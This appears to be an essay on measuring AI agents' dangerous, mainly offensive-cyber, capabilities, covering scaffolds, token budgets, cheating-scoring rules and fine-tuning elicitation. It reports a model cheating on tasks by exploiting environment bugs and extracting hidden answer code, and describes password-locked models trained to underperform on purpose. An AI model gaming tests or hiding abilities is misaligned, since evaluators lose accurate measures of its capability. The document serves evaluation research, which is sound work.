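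A scaffold that helps one model may also do nothing for another. Developers often test their own model in their own scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, points out that comparing agents that run on different models cannot show whether a difference comes from the scaffold or the model.

The solution is a crossed design, in which researchers test every model with every scaffold. The score of model $m$ with scaffold $a$ can then be written as

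$$y_{ma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_a + \gamma_{ma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all combinations, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average across scaffolds is above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_a$ is the same for the scaffold's average across models. The interaction term, $\gamma_{ma}$, is how much better or worse this model does with this scaffold than the other terms predict.

A tester with only one scaffold cannot separate $\alpha_m$ from $\gamma_{ma}$. Suppose model X succeeds in 30% of tasks with a plain scaffold and 70% with an elaborate one, while model Y succeeds in 45% and 55% (invented figures). Both models average 50% across the two scaffolds, but a tester would rank Y first using only the plain scaffold and X first using only the elaborate one.

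### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, which included tests of whether language models could find and exploit memory flaws in small programs. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with one input that would trigger the flaw. It could not write out its reasoning or run the program. All the models did poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

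Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, considered this format unrealistically difficult, because people who look for vulnerabilities form a hypothesis, test it and try again. They built Naptime, a system that let a model do the same. It gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way to report success, which triggered an automatic check. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

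Their headline result was that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. Both comparisons exaggerate the effect of the tools. The old scores came from single attempts, while the new ones used the best of 20. The 0.24 was not even an earlier score of the model that reached 0.76, GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 0.16. Fortunately, Glazunov and Brand also ran the original prompt 20 times, which allows a fairer comparison:

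| Best of 20 attempts | Buffer overflow, original prompt | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, original prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The gains are still large. Under the original prompt, no model fully solved any buffer overflow task, and all the scores came from partial credit. The memory corruption gains are less certain, because some of those programs had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's gain shrank from 34 points to 23.

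On the buffer overflow tests, the two GPT models scored almost the same under the original prompt but 79 points apart with Naptime, so Meta's format had hidden a large difference between them. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to chain several tool calls. However, their prompt did not mention that the task was to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence about this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. So some of the apparent inability to use tools was probably confusion about the task.

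Naptime changed several things at once, including how much the model could reason, the tools it had and the feedback it got after each step, so the results show only the combined effect.

Google's team renamed the project Big Sleep. Willison (2024) reported that the team used a system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for a fix before release. Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the team's view that the results were highly experimental and that a target-specific fuzzer (a program that feeds software varied inputs until it crashes) would probably have been at least as effective.

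Models have improved since then. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Willison's summary of the results. These figures compare two models, so they don't measure how much the tools contributed.

### A layer between the model and the commands

The Naptime tasks involved one program at a time. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, each with known vulnerabilities and no defenders. They counted a network as a success if the system obtained at least one critical asset, such as a sensitive database, in at least one of five attempts of up to 75 minutes each.

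With the best earlier tool, which had the model write the commands itself, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. Singer and colleagues then put a software layer called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model chose among five kinds of high-level task, and conventional programs turned each choice into commands. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, and on 28 of them it succeeded in all five attempts.

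With the full Incalmo layer, ten models from three companies succeeded on between six and nine of the ten networks they were tested on. When the researchers removed the high-level tasks and left 19 low-level ones, no model succeeded on any network. The layer also mattered more than model size. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models with the earlier tool succeeded on only two.

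Incalmo may have done the hard part, much as a calculator does the addition for a model that calls it. There is some evidence for this, since Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks where Singer and colleagues had it both plan the attack and carry out all five kinds of task itself. However, Caldera, an existing attack program that works without a language model, made little progress on the same ten networks, so conventional software alone is not always enough. Because Caldera differs from Incalmo in many ways, a better control would be Incalmo with a fixed script in place of the model. If the script succeeded on six of the ten networks, the weakest of the models would have added nothing.

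### The same effect on a puzzle benchmark

Tools can matter just as much on harmless tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score measures how efficiently the system plays compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness (or scaffold) and 99.9% with another in September 2026.

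The two harnesses differed in what the model could remember, not in how it could act in the games. On the Standard harness, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories into summaries, using features OpenAI had designed for its models.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so they aren't quite comparable. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the high setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, and with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The reasoning setting made a large difference with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but very little with the Provider Adapter. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000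 for the other.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and summaries. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

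Differences this large easily produce misleading comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness score compares models under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is usually the relevant one for a dangerous capability.

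Using the same harness for every model can also favor some models over others, because developers train models to work in particular ways. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that every model its researchers fine-tuned in one scaffold got worse in at least one other. But a model doesn't always perform best in its developer's own software. In *CVE-Factory* (2026), a test of repairing known vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27.8% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 42.3% in another scaffold, Terminus-2.

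### Whether model rankings survive a change of scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether a better scaffold raises every model's score by the same amount. If it did, testers could rely on one scaffold to find the most capable model. The study ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of research and reasoning questions that require web searches and file reading. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In another, the same model served as planner, actor and rater. The third had the model write a plan first and then carry it out.

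The largest effect was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where accuracy rose from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by a fault in the provider's software. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds from 28 points to 14.

The order of the models also changed between scaffolds. Without the spoiled attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat Opus by about 69% to 56% with ReAct, but lost by 75% to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The tools could explain part of this, since the ReAct version had a different web tool and no text editor. But the order also changed between the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools. Gemini scored 86% with the plan-first scaffold, while Opus scored no more than 84%. That lead is small enough to be chance, and if the spoiled attempts count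 as failures, Gemini is ahead of Opus with all three scaffolds. These results are therefore only suggestive evidence that the ranking changed, but much better evidence that scaffolds help some models more than others.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier questions (again excluding the spoiled attempts), but on the harder ones Opus, the most capable, gained the most. In Naptime, too, the stronger models generally gained more on the buffer overflow tests. *PieArena* (2026), a study of negotiation, instead found large gains for weaker models and modest ones for the best. This may be because a scaffold helps most when a model is good enough to use it but not already close to the highest possible score. If so, whether strong or weak models gain more depends on how hard the tasks are.

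Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used far more data, about 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks. The data covered 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds, although many combinations were missing. They estimated how well a benchmark ranks the underlying models with a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

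There are $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds. The variance $\sigma_M^2$ measures lasting differences between models, which are what the tester wants to know about, so the other terms are noise. The term $\sigma_{IM}^2$ arises because some models do better on particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ arises because some do better with particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. The formula leaves out any benefit a scaffold gives all models equally, because that benefit doesn't change their order.

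Adding tasks increases $n_i$, which shrinks two of the noise terms but does not change $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, so the remedy for that benchmark is to test more scaffolds.

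The benchmarks ranked complete systems very reliably, with coefficients from 0.94 to 0.99, but the coefficients for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A related measure, the similarity between model rankings under two different scaffolds, ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reproducing scientific results. These figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58. Still, model rankings seem to carry over between scaffolds much better on some benchmarks than on others.

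Hardy and colleagues also estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks a system solves without changing its total. This matters for dangerous capabilities because two scaffolds could both yield a score of 40% while only one lets the model complete the step an attacker needs.

There is a little evidence from security tasks. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reports tests of three models with three scaffolds on known flaws in web software. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with the OpenHands scaffold, at 22.5% to GPT-4.1's 20.0%, while GPT-4.1 scored highest with each of the other two. The margin with OpenHands is small, so the change in which model led may be due to chance.

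Some results point towards more stable rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used a subset of a benchmark's tasks to predict scores and rankings on the full benchmark. Across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, predictions of exact scores got worse when the scaffold changed, but predictions of rank order held up. However, such rank predictions can work well even if a model's position depends heavily on its scaffold.

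*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses entries on a leaderboard for SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairing software. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. For scaffolds, the median gap between models was 12.0 points. A formula with no interaction term, which assumes that each scaffold shifts all models equally, fitted a connected part of the leaderboard almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.989$). This is weak evidence for that assumption, because the formula has 16 adjustable numbers and that part had only 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models, so the formula would fit well almost regardless of whether there were interactions.

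### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, and said it had autonomously found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort replied that the advantage in this field lies in the system, not the model. Fort founded AISLE, whose business is an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

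Fort took code in which Mythos had found flaws, isolated the relevant function, and gave it to eight cheaper models, several of them small and openly available. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight flagged a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that was among Anthropic's main examples. Only one recovered the full chain of reasoning for a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

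One objection is that someone had already done the hard part by picking out the function. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding one in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and that some prompts contained hints. Still, he argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in the same way. He may be right, but the test didn't include such a scaffold, so it provides no evidence on whether a small model could direct one successfully.

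The materials a test supplies can matter a great deal. In *ReproBench* (2026), agents had to reproduce known vulnerabilities given only each flaw's public identifier, without the source code or a prepared environment. They succeeded on 5.3% of flaw-model pairs. Reproducing known flaws is a different task from finding new ones, and there is no matching figure for the same flaws with everything supplied, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is. It does suggest that benchmarks that supply the code and environment skip a difficult step.

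The models also raised false alarms. After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18.

At that rate of false alarms, scanning a codebase with 10,000 functions and one real flaw would produce more than 6,600 false reports along with the true one. The rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, since the repaired function looks almost the same as the flawed one, but even 1% would mean about 100 false reports for each real flaw. Automatic checks could remove many of them, and Fort sees this as a reason why the system around the model is vital. The false reports are equally a reason not to infer much from the result of 18 out of 18.

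AISLE's record with its own system is better evidence for Fort's view than the test. Fort counts over 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits the company with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A good system can therefore find real flaws without Mythos. But AISLE used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show that small models are enough.

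A crossed experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would give Mythos and several small models the same complete codebases, with no hints and the same budget. Each model would work once with a bare command line and once with a full discovery system like AISLE's. Some codebases would contain unpublished flaws, and others only repaired code. The researchers would count confirmed flaws and false reports.

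If Fort is right, the small models with the full system should find nearly as many flaws as Mythos with the same system, and many more than Mythos with a bare command line. If the model matters most, Mythos should be far ahead of the small models in both conditions. If Mythos is far ahead only with the command line, that would suggest a good system can make up for a weaker model. The researchers should score working exploits separately, because Fort accepts that building them may depend more on the best models.

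### Tools that nobody has built yet

A crossed experiment covers only the scaffolds that the researchers include. If a company had tested Sonnet 4 on the 40 simulated networks with the best earlier tool, it would have found 3 successes and might have concluded that the model was of little use for such attacks. To correct that conclusion, the company would have needed to test the model with Incalmo or a similar tool. Testing on more networks would not have helped, and neither would testing the other available models, which did no better with the tools of the time.

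*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a new scaffold, ARTEMIS, which significantly outperformed several others, including Incalmo, in a real-world test. The comparison was not entirely even, because Incalmo accepted only a list of targets while most of the others also received full instructions. Still, the result suggests that the best scaffold for one kind of network may not be the best for another, so a tester can't simply adopt the scaffold that won an earlier experiment.

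The best score so far is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do with better tools. If the best of three scaffolds scores 5%, a fourth might still score 90%, though better tools can't add much to a score of 99.9%. Failures by several independent teams with very different designs would be more reassuring than failures by one team.

Testers can at least report how much effort they put into a model's tools. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and less on the others. METR treats the resulting figures as reasonable lower bounds. The ten professionals in the European code's example would have about 130 person-weeks over three months. Even if they spent most of that time on the attack itself, they could put far more work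 into their tools than METR did.

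## Experiments that change the computing budget and preparation

Testers can get a different result from the same model and scaffold by letting the system run longer. This is the easiest change for an attacker to make, since it costs money but takes almost no skill. Preparation, such as further training or gathering information about the target, takes more work, and testers can rarely be sure they have done enough.

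### A 32-step attack at different budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published several studies of computing budgets in 2026. In March, its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed in two simulated attacks.

The longer attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to the takeover of a corporate network with no defenders. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, and later raised the estimate to 20. With 10 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's much newer Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This seems to be a relative gain in the number of steps, because AISI's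 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at the larger budget.

Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget $C$:

$$\text{steps}(C) \approx a + b \log_{10} C$$

For Opus 4.6, $b$ is about 6, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about six steps. If that continued, the model would need about 40 billion tokens to complete all 32. This is a crude extrapolation, since AISI tested only up to 100 million tokens and some steps are much harder than others. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack.

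In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6 at the same budget, so using the better model added about as many steps as a tenfold increase in tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

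The other attack has seven steps and targets an industrial control system, the type of computer system that runs machinery in a factory or power station. The most recent models in the March paper completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and never more than three.

These budgets are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A test that stops at 2 million tokens therefore allows less computing than even an amateur attacker could afford.

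### Drawing a capability curve

A capability curve shows performance at every budget up to the largest one tested. Testers don't have to run a separate experiment for each point. They can let every attempt run to the maximum and record when it first succeeds, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did. For tasks with a simple pass or fail, the curve is

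$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $s_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ever succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The term $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if this happened within a budget of $t$ tokens. For example, if three attempts succeed after 1, 4 and 30 million tokens and a fourth never does, the success rate is 25% at 2 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. The method assumes that the system would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. A system that knew it had few tokens left might have tried something quicker.

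If a system's score is still rising with its computing budget when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the system could do with a larger budget. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models kept improving at large budgets, while older ones improved less. The samples were large enough to show this pattern but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

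Even a budget of "100 million tokens" is ambiguous unless the report says how it counts repeated text. A scaffold resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and providers usually store this text and charge less for it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of 14 open-ended tasks, counts these repeated tokens in full. Leaving them out would move its curves sideways without changing their shape, but two reports that count differently could give very different budgets for the same attempt.

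### Time horizons

Testers often summarise a model's results as a *time horizon*, the length of task it can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success. To estimate it, testers fit a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p(h)}{1-p(h)} = a - b\ln h$$

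where $p(h)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $h$ hours. Setting $p(h)$ to 0.8 and solving for $h$ gives the horizon:

$$H_{80} = \exp\left(\frac{a - \ln 4}{b}\right)$$

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. That means the model should succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes.

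Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared models' 80% horizons at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the best models at the time rose from about 2 hours to 14.

The increase in the horizon is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful. In May, the longest task in the set was 12 hours, and only six tasks were at least eight hours long. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour estimate is longer than any task AISI tested. AISI also wrote in May that, without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons at all.

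### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. Suppose a system uses 1 million tokens for each hour a person would need to do a task. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it can finish a two-hour task but must fail a ten-hour one, even if it could do every part of it. This budget therefore fully tests the system only on short tasks.

AISI found this relationship in 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. It held even when AISI counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasteful attempts can't fully explain it. AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a week's work takes billions, though tasks vary considerably around the trend.

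The Last Ones fits this pattern because no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A more recent example is Zero Energy, a better-protected simulated network that AISI reported on in December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time, and its median attempt used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of those successes into failures.

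The budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend in 80% horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the horizon doubled in $1/1.6$, or about 63%, of the time. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The trends differ because newer models benefit more from extra tokens, and much of that benefit doesn't appear at a small budget.

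AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its regular series so that it can compare new models with old ones on the same terms. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, but the resulting horizon isn't a sound basis for judging what an attacker could do with a new model.

Some scaffolds may also score higher because they work faster. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, OpenAI's models scored much higher with the company's own Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2 under the standard time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that most of this gap disappeared when its researchers extended the time limits by up to 32 times.

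### Where more tokens add little

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The gains, averaged across the models, varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
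| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

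The real exception is HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens and giving them over 600 times as many achieved almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, which it can't do in a medical conversation. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, the scaffold may have suited the task badly, or the AI judge may no longer have been able to distinguish between good answers.

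The plateau applies only to tokens spent on a single long attempt. When the researchers divided the 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt reached the median score, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. But someone still has to recognise the good answer. A hacker can try ten exploits and see which one works, while a beginner with ten different answers to a medical or laboratory question may not know which to trust.

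If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed. But dividing a budget among too many attempts can reduce each attempt's chance of success to zero. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would use as many tokens as one attempt with 100 million, but no model has finished it with fewer than 30 million. A report should therefore state both the total budget and how the tester divided it.

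Extra spending does not help all security work equally. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending. On a defensive benchmark that involves investigating attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher.

### How to count an attempt that cheats

Testers can also get very different figures from identical attempts. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, using a 50% chance of success instead of AISI's 80%. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task doesn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

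METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rule puts the task beyond the model's 50% horizon. When this happens on many long tasks, the three rules can produce widely different horizon estimates.

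Each rule for scoring a cheating attempt makes an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Leaving it out assumes that the honest attempts are typical of the rest. In METR's case, leaving out such attempts also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting the attempt as a success assumes that the model's trick is as good as a solution.

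Which of these is right depends on the purpose. An employer who wants working software should treat an answer obtained by cheating as a failure. But if a tester wants to know whether a system could break out of a restricted environment, exploiting a bug in that environment may be the capability they are looking for. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so under the usual rule, a model's propensity to cheat affects what is supposed to be a measure of its capability.

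### Preparation through information and training

An attacker can prepare by learning about the target. *RangeFactory* (2026) tests the effect of this by giving four models different levels of information about a large set of simulated networks. At the lowest level, the models received only an entry address and an objective. The next level added a map of the network, which made only a modest difference. The highest level also listed the services on the target machines, their known vulnerabilities and the necessary passwords. This substantially improved the results of all four models, partly because they no longer had to find that information during the attack. Testers should provide only the information that the attacker in their threat model could find out beforehand.

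Fine-tuning is a more powerful form of preparation because it changes the model's parameters. Testers may train the model on examples of good solutions, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. If the model already has the relevant knowledge but refuses, misunderstands the format or uses its tools badly, a little training may be enough to show what it can do.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning can reveal a model's hidden abilities. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise, so they knew the ability was there. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore it without the password, and training on one kind of task sometimes unlocked others too. This is good evidence that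 fine-tuning can reveal abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden, but weaker evidence about naturally occurring ones, which may be harder to bring out.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) found that training small models under a fixed token limit improved their accuracy within that limit but reduced their gains from larger budgets. A tester who fine-tunes a model on short attempts could therefore underestimate what it would do in long ones.

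### When training creates a capability

If a model fails a task before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards, it's unclear whether the training revealed an ability or created one. In an extreme case, a developer could take a nearly untrained model and train it on thousands of worked examples of attacks. It would be strange to say the original model could already carry out those attacks.

The mathematics of a common form of reinforcement learning makes the disagreement more precise. The training rewards success but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Say that the original model succeeds with probability $p$, each success earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the new success rate $q$ satisfies

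$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The training multiplies the odds of success by a constant. It makes successful outputs more common but adds none that the original model could never have produced, so if $p$ is zero, $q$ is zero too. This supports calling the training elicitation.

The probability $p$ is almost never exactly zero. Even UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, has a tiny chance of writing a working exploit. If any positive probability counted as a hidden ability, training would never count as creating an ability. It seems more sensible to ask how small $p$ is. Raising a success rate from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99, while reaching 50% from one in a billion multiplies them by about a billion. In the second case, the tester would also need about a billion attempts, on average, to get one success to reward.

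Demonstrations avoid this search because a person or another model supplies the successes. They may also supply the missing knowledge, so the formula doesn't show whether the model already had the skill. Giving a weaker model the same training would be a useful control. If it improves just as much, the training data probably contained most of the skill. If only the stronger model improves, the data probably relied on something already in that model's parameters.

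The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, who needs access to the parameters, or to a service that allows fine-tuning, and enough money for the training. It matters more to a company deciding whether to withhold a model, because if most of the skill comes from the training data, an attacker could use that data on another model and withholding this one would achieve little.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker with a small computing budget could improve an AI system without outside help. The attacker could repeat attempts, allow more steps, refine the prompts and the workflow, or train the model on its own successes. With 8 hours of computation on an H100, a standard AI chip, the attacker could improve performance on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, by more than 40% relative to the starting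 point. For example, a system that solved half the puzzles would then solve over 70%. The result shows that a test of the original system can become outdated within a day. It doesn't show that the same effort would help as much in attacking a company, which is much harder than solving these puzzles.

### From a failed test to a claim of inability

Suppose testers try hard to get a model to carry out an attack and fail. To conclude that it cannot, they need another premise, which is that they would probably have succeeded if it could. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before testing, that the model is capable, and $m$ the probability that the testers would miss the capability if it were there. If an incapable model never passes, then after a failed test

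$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + 1 - \pi}$$

If $\pi$ is 30% and testers would miss a real capability half the time, there is still an 18% chance that the model has the capability after they find nothing. If they would miss it only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 2%. The argument therefore depends on $m$, the probability of a miss, which testers seldom know.

Running more attempts with the same setup doesn't help much in estimating what a system could do with a better scaffold that nobody has tried. If a system fails all ten attempts, a standard calculation puts its success rate below 26% with 95% confidence, but that figure applies only to the system and conditions tested.

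In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. A success proves that the model can do something, but a failure may only reflect the tester's lack of skill. They accept that evaluations can assess certain misuse risks if the evaluators make enough effort. Their objection is therefore strongest against a claim that no one could get the model to do something, and weaker against a claim that particular people with limited resources couldn't.

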